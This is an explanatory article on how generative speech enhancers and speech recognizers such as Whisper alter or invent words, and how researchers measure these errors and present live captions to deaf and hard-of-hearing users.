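Pirklbauer and colleagues proposed the Levenshtein phoneme distance (LPD) to catch errors that quality scores miss. Phonemes are the speech sounds that distinguish words. A recognizer transcribes the phonemes in the output and in a clean original, and the measure counts the fewest changes that turn one sequence into the other:

LPD = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / phonemes in the original

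Levenshtein phoneme similarity (LPS) is 1 − LPD. "Fifteen" has six phonemes: f, i, f, t, ee and n. Deleting the n leaves "fifty", if we ignore the difference in stress and vowel length. The LPD is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17, and the LPS is about 0.83.

Changing the n to an m would give the same score, though most people would still understand "fifteem" as fifteen. LPS measures how many sounds changed, not how much the change matters to the listener. The same error also lowers the score less in a longer sentence. "The soup costs fifteen dollars" has about 21 phonemes, so changing only the price would leave a similarity of 0.95. The WER would be 20%, since one word in five is wrong.

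PASE's average LPS in its main test was 0.93, compared with 0.63 for the untreated recordings. This is good evidence that it preserves speech sounds better than its rivals, but a system with a high average can still get the price of the soup wrong. Calculating LPS also requires a clean original, which doesn't exist during a real conversation.

### Using the model's own probabilities

A token-based system produces a probability for every token it chooses. Yamauchi, Murata and Seki (2026), in *Confidence-Based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement*, used these probabilities to find errors without a clean original. For each recording they calculated

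confidence = (1/T) Σ log p(token at time t)

where T is the number of time steps. The system they studied, Genhancer, describes each moment with several layers of tokens. They used only the first layer, which has the greatest effect on what a listener hears.

They enhanced about 100 hours of artificially noisy speech from 107 people and compared Genhancer's confidence scores with measures that use the clean originals. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with phoneme similarity and 0.73 with word accuracy, where 1 would mean that two measures put the recordings in exactly the same order. The correlations for UTMOS were 0.74 and 0.61. A separate speech recognizer's confidence in its own transcript did slightly better than Genhancer's scores for word accuracy, at 0.77.

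In one example, Genhancer added meaningless sounds to silent parts of a recording. The output scored 4.01 on UTMOS, in the top 39% of outputs, but its confidence score was only in the top 81%. Filtering by confidence to keep the best 80% of outputs would have narrowly removed it, while a 90% cutoff would have kept it.

The researchers wanted to use the filter to clean training data. They enhanced about 280,000 noisy clips and used them to train a text-to-speech system. When they used all the clips, a speech recognizer got 20.5% of the synthetic voice's words wrong. Keeping only the most confident 70% of clips reduced this to 18.1%, but keeping only half raised it to 20.2%, probably because too little data remained. A developer can discard doubtful clips with little loss, but a listener can't do the same with sentences she needs to hear in a conversation.

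### A live warning or a return to the original

A phone or hearing device could use the same probabilities to warn its user when a word is doubtful, for instance by vibrating. The woman could then ask the waiter to repeat the price. Nobody has tested Genhancer's score this way, and averaging over a whole recording would hide many single-word errors.

If a system processes a recording with 100 time steps and gives 95 tokens a probability of 0.9 but the five tokens at the end of "fifteen" only 0.1, the average log-probability is −0.215. A recording in which every token has a probability of 0.8 scores slightly worse, at −0.223, even though it has no obvious weak point. A live warning system would need to check each short stretch separately, and the published correlations don't show how well that would work.

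A system can also assign a high probability to the wrong word. If "fifty" were ten times as common as "fifteen" and the recording fitted "fifteen" only 1.2 times better, the system would give "fifty" a probability of about 89%, so a warning based on low confidence would probably not appear.

Diffusion systems don't produce token probabilities, but Chhaglani and colleagues found another sign of possible errors. They ran the system several times and measured how much the speech sounds varied between outputs. Three runs were enough to separate recordings with obvious phonetic errors from the rest with 100% accuracy. However, they had identified the errors by listening and seem to have chosen the threshold on the same recordings, so accuracy on new ones could be lower. Repeated runs can also produce the same mistake. If each run had an 89% chance of producing "fifty", three independent runs would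 all produce it about 70% of the time.

When confidence is low, the device could instead fade back to the original sound. In the transcription test, people understood more words in the untreated noise than after any of the enhancers, which supports this idea. Listeners could also tell from the returning noise that something was hard to hear. But the noise would return when the room was loudest, and people with hearing loss may need more help then. For them, fading to the output of an ordinary mask would probably be better than turning off all processing.

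A partial retreat can also happen inside the generator. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding for Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Adaptive Code-Space Grounding*, first clean the recording with a conventional enhancer, mix some of the original back in, and convert the result into tokens. These tokens serve as evidence of what the microphone picked up. The generator then scores each candidate token by

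log p(token) − λ × distance from the evidence

The distance is the number of the token's components that differ from the evidence, and λ sets how heavily it is weighted. Suppose a token that leads to "fifty" has a probability of 0.6 and differs in three components, while one that leads to "fifteen" has a probability of 0.3 and differs in one. With λ at 0, the system picks "fifty". With λ at 0.5, the scores are −2.01 and −1.70, so it picks "fifteen".

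The system sets λ for each recording based on an estimate of the remaining noise. In tests, this kept the content closer to the original, although a strong penalty can also carry over distortion from the evidence. The method works only if some trace of the right sound survives, and it doesn't show the listener which words were doubtful.

### Languages, ages and sexes

Developers have often trained and compared enhancers on the VoiceBank-DEMAND dataset. Its training set has 28 English speakers, nearly all in their early twenties, and its test set has two. In the 2025 conference paper *Evaluating Speech Enhancement Performance Across Demographics and Languages*, Giraldo, Peiro-Lilja and colleagues used 141.5 hours of volunteers' recordings in seven languages to test four neural enhancers trained on this data. They also tested spectral gating, a simple non-neural method that turns down quiet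 parts of the sound.

Predicted quality was highest for speakers aged 20 to 40 and generally fell with age. Men's recordings scored higher than women's in most comparisons. The enhancers may handle voices unlike those in their training data less well, but the quality predictors may also be biased toward some voices. One predictor gave men higher scores even when the enhancer was spectral gating, which isn't trained on voices. The original recordings may also have differed, for example if older volunteers had poorer microphones.

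To check the content, the researchers counted the clips on which a speech recognizer made more errors than it usually does for that language. The results for four of the languages show that predicted quality is a poor indicator of lost content. SGMSE+ is the diffusion system from the transcription test, and SEMamba does not use diffusion.

| Language | Predicted quality, SGMSE+ | Clips with lost content, SGMSE+ | SEMamba | Spectral gating |
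|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.75 | 29.6% | 23.8% | 26.4% |
| Catalan | 2.08 | 27.0% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Spanish | 2.08 | 24.6% | 14.5% | 19.1% |
| French | 2.24 | 41.4% | 36.0% | 38.9% |

English clips had the highest predicted quality, but Spanish and Catalan clips lost content less often. SGMSE+ scored best for quality among the neural systems, but it lost content more often than spectral gating in six of the seven languages. Comparisons between systems in one language are more reliable than comparisons between languages, because each language had its own recognizer and cutoff. The paper doesn't break down lost content by age or sex, so it doesn't show whether enhancers change older people's or women's words more often.

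Listeners in a 2025 competition also rated enhanced speech in several languages. According to *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025), generative and hybrid systems scored 3.21 out of 5 in English, 3.14 in Chinese, 3.07 in German and 3.03 in Japanese. Other neural enhancers scored 0.12 to 0.17 points lower in each language. These ratings measure sound quality, not whether the generative systems kept the words.

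### Recordings, calls and hearing aids

Generative enhancement is easiest to use on recordings, where a delay doesn't matter. Adobe's tool is a commercial example, and developers also use the technique to clean speech for training other models. A podcast editor can check a suspicious word against the original file, but may not notice every word that has changed.

On a call, a listener usually cannot replay the original audio. Companies with an interest in calls and wearable devices are working on generative enhancement. Some of PASE's developers work in Cisco's collaboration division, and most of *ArtiFree*'s developers work at Meta. But Shetu and colleagues note that most generative models are hard to deploy because of their size, while consumer devices already widely use non-generative neural enhancers.

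Hearing aids have much tighter limits on model size and computation. PASE has 382 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the network in Phonak's Audéo Sphere, and needs about 21 billion multiply-and-add operations per second of sound. StoRM, the diffusion system it was compared with, needs about 9,500 billion. A single run of the diffusion system that Chhaglani and colleagues tested took 0.97 seconds per second of sound on a desktop graphics card, barely fast enough to keep up. Using fewer steps allowed three runs in about the same time.

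A hearing aid also has to deliver each sound within about 10 milliseconds, so processing speech as fast as it arrives is not enough. One group of tokens in L3-SE covers 80 milliseconds of sound, so a hearing aid using it would exceed the limit just by waiting for enough sound to fill the group. Systems that use later sounds to work out earlier ones would have to wait even longer.

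## Whisper and the transcription of things nobody said

Someone who relies on a transcript may never hear the original speech. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognizer, in September 2022. It is accurate on most recordings, but *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Some of the additions described killings, and others named people the speaker had never mentioned.

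The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to speak. Interviewees retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers used nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people, cut into 13,140 segments of roughly a sentence each. About 23 hours came from people with aphasia and the rest from a control group.

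### Running the same recording twice

The researchers ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, while correct text usually stayed the same. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began with a small mistake, "Take the bread and add butter". The April transcript then described softened butter in a mixing bowl, while the May one described dipping sticks in egg wash.

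A program picked out segments in which the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. The method misses any invention that was the same in both transcripts, so the true number was probably higher.

The 40 hours of speech contained about one affected segment every 13 minutes, counting any segment that went wrong in either run. There were 312 transcripts with invented text across the two runs, an average of 156 each, so transcribing the recordings once would have produced an invention about every 15 minutes.

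Of the 312 transcripts, 38% contained at least one of three kinds of harmful text:

- Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes (19%)
- False names, relationships or health conditions (13%)
- False authority, such as a link to a website or thanks to an audience (8%)

One speaker was describing a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added that someone had "killed a number of people". Another was telling the story of Cinderella, and Whisper ended the transcript with "Thank you for watching!" A reader would probably dismiss the thanks, but might believe that the first speaker had mentioned a killing. The 38% figure is based on the content of the invented text and doesn't measure whether anyone was harmed.

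### Why the text continues when the speech stops

Whisper has two main parts. An encoder turns the recording into numbers that describe the sound, and a decoder uses them to write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole transcript is

p(text | audio) = p(w₁ | audio) × p(w₂ | w₁, audio) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

Whisper predicts each token from the recording and the tokens before it. When speech is clear, the recording largely determines the next word. During a pause or loud noise, the earlier text has more influence, much as generative speech enhancers tend to produce common speech sounds when the noise is heavy.

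When the speaker stops, the decoder should produce an end marker. Suppose that during a long, noisy pause it gives the word "In" a probability of 0.40 and the end marker 0.35, so it writes "In". Few sentences in its training data end with that word, so the end marker is now very unlikely until the sentence is complete. This could explain why Whisper adds whole sentences, and why a few words about bread and butter turned into a recipe.

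Koenecke and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation as a hypothesis, and later evidence mostly supports it. In a 2025 experiment, Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Much of that text was stock phrases, such as those found in subtitles. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio from the web, where a video may well end with music and a caption thanking viewers.

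A recognizer's design also seems to affect how often it hallucinates. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested about 20 models and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge which transcripts contained hallucinations. Two models that label the sound directly, without a text-writing decoder, generally had fewer hallucinations relative to their other errors. On one set of conversations, one of these models, HuBERT, got 21.3% of words wrong and hallucinated in 2.4% of transcripts, while Whisper large-v3 got 15.5% of words wrong and hallucinated in 7.9%. On medical conversations, however, HuBERT hallucinated more often than Whisper, at 12.0% compared with 4.5%.

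In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last layer of the encoder in two other speech recognizers. Nearly every transcript from one, and most from the other, then shared no four-word sequence with the speech, but the output was garbled or repetitive. A language model classified 354 outputs from this and related experiments, and none was a fluent invention. The researchers conclude that a recognizer must lose its connection to the sound before it can invent fluent text, but that something else must also happen.

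### Pauses, stutters and unusual speech

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of audio segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. When Koenecke and colleagues compared people of similar age, education and other characteristics, the gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% versus 1.1%.

Pauses are part of the reason. On average, 41% of a segment from someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an invention while holding the others constant. The coefficient for the share of the recording without speech was 0.951. The difference between the groups would therefore multiply the odds by

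e^(0.951 × (0.41 − 0.15)) ≈ 1.28

Longer pauses alone would raise the odds of Whisper transcribing something nobody said by about 28%. Longer sentences also raised the odds, but people with aphasia said fewer words per segment, which partly offset the effect of their pauses.

Noise during the pauses may matter more than silence. In a follow-up paper, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the same five researchers edited 241 recordings in seven ways and ran them through Whisper in February 2024. Adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not significantly increase invented text, but adding loud noise throughout and cutting the recording off early both did. When a recording was cut off, Whisper often added a word or two to finish the sentence.

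Stuttering poses a different problem because the speaker makes sounds that don't yet form a word. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, tested two versions of Whisper on about 2,600 three-second podcast clips. Both researchers stutter, and they checked every suspected invention by hand.

| Speech in the clip | Inventions, Whisper large-v2 | Inventions, Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3% | 0.9% |
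| Any stutter | 14% | 2.9% |
| Prolonged sounds | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Repeated sounds | 22.6% | 6.9% |

The newer version made up text much less often, but stuttered clips were still about three times as likely as fluent ones to contain invented text. Some of the additions were insulting. When one speaker repeated a sound in "earth", large-v3 wrote "oink" six times. Such short clips give a recognizer little context, so the rates may be lower in a full conversation.

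Many speech recognizers have probably been trained on too little unusual speech. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, studied dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the speech muscles. Giving ten models a written description of the speaker's condition brought almost no real improvement and often made the transcripts worse. Training one of the models on recordings of dysarthric speech cut its word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%, even for speakers who were not in the training data. The study measured word errors in general, so it doesn't show whether invented text fell by as much.

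The people most likely to receive a false transcript may also have the most trouble correcting it. Aphasia often affects writing and typing as well as speech, which makes voice software more useful to people who have it. If the software adds a threat to the transcript of someone's job interview or call to a government office, they may struggle to explain that they never said it.

### Two transcripts with the same score

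Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, so it can hide an invention. Suppose someone says these 20 words:

"My brother came over on Sunday and we talked about the house, then he drove home before it got dark."

| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| "My brother came on Sunday and we talked about a house, then drove home before it was dark." | 2 missing words, 2 substitutions | 4/20 = 20% |
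| "My brother came over on Sunday and we talked about the house, then he drove home before it got dark. I will kill him." | 4 added words | 4/20 = 20% |

The first transcript is slightly clumsy but keeps the meaning. The second transcribes every spoken word correctly but adds a four-word threat to commit murder. In a recording with 1,500 spoken words, that addition would raise the WER by less than 0.3 percentage points.

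Invented text can even get a better WER than no text at all. *Mega-ASR* (2026) describes a recording made far from the microphone. Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced a fluent transcript unrelated to the speech, while another model, Qwen3-ASR, returned nothing. The invented transcript scored better, with a WER of 86.1% against 100% for the empty one, although a reader can at least see from an empty transcript that something went wrong. The developers of a competing model chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often either system fails.

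Flagging transcripts with a high word error rate (WER) would not reliably identify the ones that contain invented text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to difficult clips and mark any text that did not correspond to the sound. Invented text appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, while many transcripts with a much higher WER contained none.

### Have newer recognizers stopped inventing text?

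Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 affected segments in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI updated Whisper, and only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain a drop this large, since 125 of the segments had produced invented text in both earlier runs.

However, retesting only the segments that had failed before can't reveal new failures, so the researchers also reran a random sample of 250 segments and found one new invention. At that rate, about 53 of the 13,140 segments would have new inventions, and the total would have fallen from 187 to about 65, not 12. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but the improvement was probably smaller than the retest alone suggests.

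The same paper described inventions as a problem specific to OpenAI, because services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced none on the 187 segments. But the researchers had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, and another recognizer might fail on different ones. The sample is also small. Even if the segments had been chosen at random, a service that produced no inventions on them could still have a true rate as high as about 3/187, or 1.6%, with 95% confidence. That is slightly above Whisper's own rate.

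Later work shows that other companies' recognizers also invent text. Barański and colleagues ran seven models, including three from Nvidia, on 57,390 clips from companies' earnings calls. Annotators then checked 3,611 of the clips on which the models disagreed most. The models invented text in 21% to 44% of the checked clips, depending on the model.

Those rates are high because the researchers chose difficult clips. Even if none of the unchecked clips contained an error, the confirmed errors would amount to 1% to 3% of all clips, depending on the model. Many of the inventions were minor, such as a stray "okay" or "thank you". But GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to assess severity, rated more than a quarter of each model's inventions as seriously changing the meaning.

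Brief noises can still cause large errors in recent systems. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted three or five bursts of noise, each shorter than half a second, between stretches of speech. Across seven widely used recognizers, the average word error rate on English conversations rose from 19.9% to 87.6%. On sentences read aloud, it rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%. On Japanese conversations, the character error rate reached 138.7%. Missing and substituted characters can account for at most 100%, so the recognizers must have added at least 38.7 characters for every 100 spoken. These figures include repeated words as well as fluent inventions.

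Some newer systems connect a speech encoder to a large language model. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two of these, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. They rarely hallucinated on the cleaner of two speech collections, but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisier telephone calls.

Whisper's rate of invented text has fallen, but the problem has spread beyond Whisper, or was always wider than the first study suggested. The later tests used different recordings and definitions, so their percentages don't form a trend. Nobody seems to have repeated the AphasiaBank count on a recognizer released in 2026.

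### How to audit a recognizer

Mei and colleagues tested six commercial services on 6,185 longer segments from AphasiaBank. They found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in 56 segments, or at least 0.9% of the total, and 53 of those came from people with aphasia. The paper appeared in June 2026, but the transcripts date from October 2023, so it is mainly useful as a guide to running an audit. The researchers recommend three changes to the usual method.

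The first is to compare several ways of cleaning up the text before calculating WER. One speaker in the study started with "H- h- he he wanted to", then hesitated and repeated other words before finishing with "having a ball". The full transcript of the sentence has 15 words and fragments. If a recognizer writes "He wanted to, they were having a ball", it has seven omissions and a WER of 47% against the full transcript, but a WER of 0% against a version that leaves out hesitations and repetitions. The choice of cleaning method can change which service ranks first. Whisper did better than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning but worse with extensive cleaning.

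Mei and colleagues asked people with aphasia which version of a transcript they wanted, and all six who answered chose the cleanest. They felt it best reflected what they had meant to say. But Sridhar and Wu argue that a word-for-word transcript gives people who stutter control over how their speech appears. A speech therapist may also need every repetition to track a patient's progress. An auditor therefore has to know what the transcript is for before deciding what counts as an error.

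The second change is to report results for smaller groups. The average WER was 11.7% for people with anomic aphasia, a mild form in which speech stays fluent, but 30.5% for those with global aphasia, the most severe form. Whisper ranked third of the six services for the first group and last for the second, so an overall ranking could lead someone with severe aphasia to choose the wrong service. Only 12 participants had global aphasia, so the ranking for that group is less certain.

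The third is to use several measures, including a separate count of inventions. Mei and colleagues used automatic scores to select the 1,198 transcripts most likely to contain inventions, then reviewed them by hand. When a transcript looked suspicious, they listened to the recording to rule out an ordinary mishearing.

Manual checks would probably make up most of the cost of such an audit. The segments last about 83 hours in total, so running them through six services means processing about 500 hours of sound, which costs about $300 at an assumed price of one cent per minute. The researchers also checked 3,425 files for problems such as the interviewer's voice. If each of those checks takes one minute, each review of a transcript for invented text takes five, and reviewers earn $40 an hour, the manual work costs about $6,300. Reviewing 1,198 transcripts from every service, instead of concentrating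 on Whisper, would raise this to about $26,000. Recruiting and interviewing users would cost extra.

A large company could easily afford this, but a patients' organization might not be able to. The results also go out of date quickly. Google has released two new versions of its recognizer since the researchers collected their transcripts.

Automatic detection isn't yet reliable enough to replace the reviewers. Sayed and colleagues used a rule that flagged transcripts if they shared no four-word sequence with the correct text. A language model classified only 9 of the 301 flagged transcripts as fluent inventions, and most of the others were ordinary errors in short sentences. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper large-v3 caught 58.5% of the transcripts that contained inventions, and 53.9% of its flags were correct.

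### Medical notes without a recording

By 2024, clinicians had used Nabla, a transcription tool built on Whisper, for more than 7 million medical visits, according to an Associated Press investigation that Mei and colleagues cite. An invented sentence in a medical note could affect a patient's treatment long after the visit. In one AphasiaBank recording, a speaker described having a serious viral illness, and Whisper added that the person had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

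A doctor would notice that no such drug exists, but if Whisper had written "amoxicillin", the sentence would look normal. If the clinic kept the recording, the doctor could listen to those few seconds and check whether anyone said the word. If the clinic deleted the recording, the doctor can compare the note with memory, the prescription record and what the patient says. These checks may show that the patient never took amoxicillin, but they can't always show whether the patient mentioned it. They also work poorly for symptoms, family history and other details that may not be recorded anywhere else.

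Clinics may delete recordings to protect patients' privacy, but they could keep each one until the doctor has approved the note. Before then, they could run the recognizer twice and highlight any differences between the two transcripts, as well as any text produced where the recording has no detectable speech. The doctor would then know which sentences to check against the recording before the clinic deletes it. Text without a highlight could still be false.

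## Live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people

A person reading live captions may have only a second or two to reply, too little time to check them the way a doctor can check a transcript before approving a medical note. Live television captions traditionally came from stenographers or from "respeakers", who repeat everything into custom speech-recognition software. Broadcasters increasingly use automatic speech recognition alone, as Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* Captions on phones and glasses are usually automatic too, because few people can have a stenographer with them in everyday life.

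### Text that changes while the reader is reading

A speech recognizer can show each word immediately as a guess, or wait for more speech and make fewer mistakes. Suppose the woman in the restaurant is using a caption app. The waiter takes four seconds to say, "We can't make the soup without nuts. Would you like the salad?" If she doesn't reply within half a second of his finishing, her friend orders the salad for her.

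| Time | App that shows guesses | App that waits two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | We can make | |
| 2 s | We can make the soup with | |
| 2.5 s | We can't make the soup without nuts. | We |
| 4 s | We can't make the soup without nuts. Would you like the salad? | We can't make the soup |
| 6 s | (no change) | We can't make the soup without nuts. Would you like the salad? |

With the first app, she might start ordering the soup after two seconds, when the text still reads like an offer. If she keeps reading, she learns about the nuts in time to answer for herself. The second app gets every word right the first time, but she doesn't see the whole question until a second and a half after her friend has ordered.

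Revisions also make captions harder to read. *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019) measures them by "erasure", the number of words a system has to delete from the end of the old text before it can write the new text:

erasure = words in the old text − words at its start that the new text keeps

After two seconds, the first app shows six words. Half a second later, it keeps only the opening "We", so the erasure is 5, although only "can" and "with" were wrong. Dividing by the seven words in the finished sentence gives a normalized erasure of about 0.71. An early correction increases erasure more than a late one because everything after it has to move or reappear.

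*Presenting Simultaneous Translation in Limited Space* (Macháček and Bojar, 2020) notes that people can't read text that changes too often, and suggests keeping the unstable words at the end, where readers can ignore them. But this flicker may do less harm than one would expect. In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022), people reading live translations scored 0.36 for comprehension without flicker and 0.33 with it, not a significant difference. The participants weren't deaf people trying to follow a conversation, so this is only indirect evidence about captions.

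Revisions also make delay harder to measure. The first app shows "can" 0.3 seconds after the waiter says "can't", but doesn't correct it until 1.8 seconds after he says it. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), the report of a working group of caption providers, researchers and community advocates, leaves open which of these should count as the delay. It also notes that the acceptable gap between speakers' turns varies across cultures, and that captions may arrive too late to be useful.

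### Television captions compared with automatic ones

Thompson and colleagues, most of whom are deaf or hard of hearing, asked 216 regular caption users to rate captions on clips from live American television. Most were deaf or hard of hearing, and 28 were hearing. The 70 clips came from news, financial, sports, talk and competition shows. Each participant watched 16 clips, and 86 took the survey again with new clips, for a total of 4,832 rated viewings.

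Some clips had the captions shown on television, and others had automatic captions from a company that supplies broadcasters. The researchers showed both kinds with and without a delay. The television captions ran an average of 8.5 seconds late, and the researchers delayed the automatic ones by about 2 seconds. Participants rated caption quality and their own understanding from 1 to 7.

| | Television captions | Automatic captions |
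|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Quality, no delay | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Quality, usual delay | 3.66 | 4.81 |
| Understanding, no delay | 5.65 | 5.70 |
| Understanding, usual delay | 4.74 | 5.49 |

Without a delay, viewers rated television captions and automatic captions almost equally. With the usual delays, they clearly preferred the automatic ones. Delay reduced the quality rating by 1.43 points for television captions and 0.39 points for automatic ones, or roughly 0.2 points per second in both cases. The advantage of automatic captions in this study therefore seems to come mostly from speed.

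This is not quite a comparison of people with machines, because the researchers couldn't confirm how any of the television captions were made, though humans probably produced most of them. Participants also judged their own understanding instead of taking a quiz, so someone who confidently misread a sentence would have reported understanding it.

Delay especially bothered hard-of-hearing participants, who rated late television captions about two points lower than synchronized ones. Many of them also listen to the sound, and a late caption conflicts with the voice and the speaker's lips. One participant preferred incomplete captions on time to better ones that lag. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a study of people correcting automatic captions live, the 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants likewise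 either relied on captions alone or combined them with hearing. Those who also listen may accept a few more errors to get captions sooner, because they can sometimes correct a wrong word by ear.

The study also adds to the evidence against relying on the word error rate (WER). Television captions had about twice the WER of automatic ones, but viewers rated the two about equally. WER accounted for about 47% of the variation in average quality ratings between clips with television captions, but only about 15% between clips with automatic ones. A regulator who set a single WER limit would therefore favor automatic captions without necessarily giving viewers better ones. WER did reflect some real differences in quality. On financial programs, it was 44.6% for television captions and 9.8% for automatic ones, and viewers rated the automatic ones much higher.

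Some countries use a measure named NER, in which trained evaluators decide how serious each error is:

NER = 100 × (N − E − R) / N

In the NER score, N is the number of words, E is the penalty for wording changes that lose some of the meaning, and R is the penalty for misrecognized words. A score of 98 or more counts as good, and only 11 of the 70 television transcripts and 4 of the 70 automatic ones reached it. NER takes far more work to calculate than WER, and it predicted viewers' ratings no better.

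### Speakers, tone and other sounds

Captions can get every word right and still leave out much of a scene. If two people disagree about the bill, captions without names can read like one person changing his mind. "Fine, you pay" could be generous or angry, depending on the tone. Word error rate (WER) doesn't measure these losses because it counts only errors in words, and evaluators usually remove punctuation and sound labels before calculating it.

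In Thompson and colleagues' study, many of the errors that NER counted in automatic captions were missing speaker labels, wrong punctuation and wrong information about sounds. Television captions more often dropped whole stretches of speech. MITRE's working group adds that a phone caller may need to know about a crying baby or a siren at the other end of the line. Surprisingly, NER didn't match viewers' ratings any better, even though it penalizes missing labels. The clips lasted two minutes at most and showed the speakers on screen, so labels may have mattered less than they would on a conference call.

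Caption glasses can show who is talking by placing the words near that person. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) tested glasses with 24 Sinhala-reading students aged 13 to 19 at a school for the deaf. A teacher presented a textbook passage while the students read captions in four positions, 300 words in each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their comprehension at 4.38 with captions directly below the speaker and 3.29 with captions in the traditional position at the bottom of the view. Their ratings for reading speed were 4.04 and 3.38. Only the teacher spoke, so the test can't show whether the students would have followed a group discussion better.

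The glasses also captioned the wearer's own voice. Five students suggested showing those words in another color, and three thought leaving them out might be less distracting. But without them, a wearer who can't hear herself well would lose a way to check how clear her speech is to the speech recognizer, and perhaps to other people.

### Marking doubtful words

Speech recognizers can give each word a confidence score, so an app could mark "can" as doubtful before correcting it to "can't". The Sinhala researchers tested this kind of marking with captions from five classroom sessions. They marked every word that scored below 0.995, a threshold from an earlier study by Berke and colleagues. The students compared italics, bold type, a red squiggly underline, an angry-face icon and no marking.

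| Marking | Clear and understandable | Easy to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Red squiggle | 4.21 | 4.28 |
| Angry face | 3.93 | 4.37 |
| Bold | 3.31 | 3.11 |
| Italics | 2.61 | 3.23 |
| None | 1.19 | 1.07 |

Students ranked the squiggle highest, followed by the angry face. The squiggle and italics were less distracting than bold or the angry face, but every marking was more distracting than no marking.

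The experiment shows which warning students liked, but it did not measure whether the warning helped them catch more errors or made them read more slowly. One student said that knowing which words were wrong would let them concentrate on lip-reading instead. That would help if the marks were mostly right.

Marks on uncertain words might not help readers. If the confidence scores were accurate, a word with a score of 0.99 would be wrong only once in 100 times, but this threshold would still mark it. Suppose a recognizer gets 50 words wrong out of 1,000, and the app marks 40 of them along with 160 correct words. Four out of five marks would be false alarms. Readers would fall behind the conversation if they checked every mark, and they would miss real errors if they learned to ignore the marks. They might also trust the ten unmarked errors more than they would in a caption with no marks.

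Underlining low-confidence words can't show where the recognizer left a word out, and it can miss an invented sentence that has a high confidence score. In a short exchange at a restaurant, repeating the important part aloud ("So the soup has nuts?") may be more useful than studying every underline.

People in the conversation can also correct the captions. In *EvolveCaptions* (2025), hearing people correct live captions of a deaf person's speech, and the recognizer adapts to that person's voice. Thompson and colleagues report that this approach can reduce later word errors. It requires a cooperative partner, who has to divide their attention between talking and proofreading.

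### Who decides the wording

Verbatim captions give readers the same words that hearing people get, including hesitations and rude remarks, but they can arrive faster than a person can read. If a speaker talks at 200 words a minute and a reader can comfortably read 150, she is 50 words behind after one minute and needs 20 seconds of silence to catch up. An editor could cut those 50 words, but the editor would then be deciding which words she can do without.

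Research gives some support to both verbatim and edited captions. Thompson and colleagues cite a study by Kuhn and others in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people preferred verbatim captions with a short delay to edited captions with a longer one. Participants still appreciated human editing when it added little delay. Some of Thompson's colleagues had earlier used a language model to edit captions, in case verbatim text was overwhelming, and found that slowing down the video and keeping the verbatim text helped more. That works for a recording, but in a live conversation a person can only ask the speaker to slow down. For televised sports, another group found that fewer captions helped deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers follow the game.

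Rules from the FCC, the US communications regulator, require television captions to match the spoken words without paraphrasing, except when time is too short. The National Association of the Deaf welcomed the rules when they came out in 2014 and wrote that its community had "long been frustrated" with poor television captions.

Thompson and colleagues suggest producing captions that are as complete as possible and letting each viewer's device adapt them. This seems the best available answer. Viewers could choose simpler text and return to the full version when a detail mattered. Simplification could still remove information a viewer needs for safety, as when a model shortens "The soup is fine unless you have a nut allergy" to "The soup is fine." An app could reduce this risk by keeping the original one tap away.

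Microsoft's Azure speech service masks swear words by default, but app developers can choose to delete them or leave them in. People reading the captions can change this only if the developer provides a setting. Google's Live Caption on Android phones lets them turn masking on or off.

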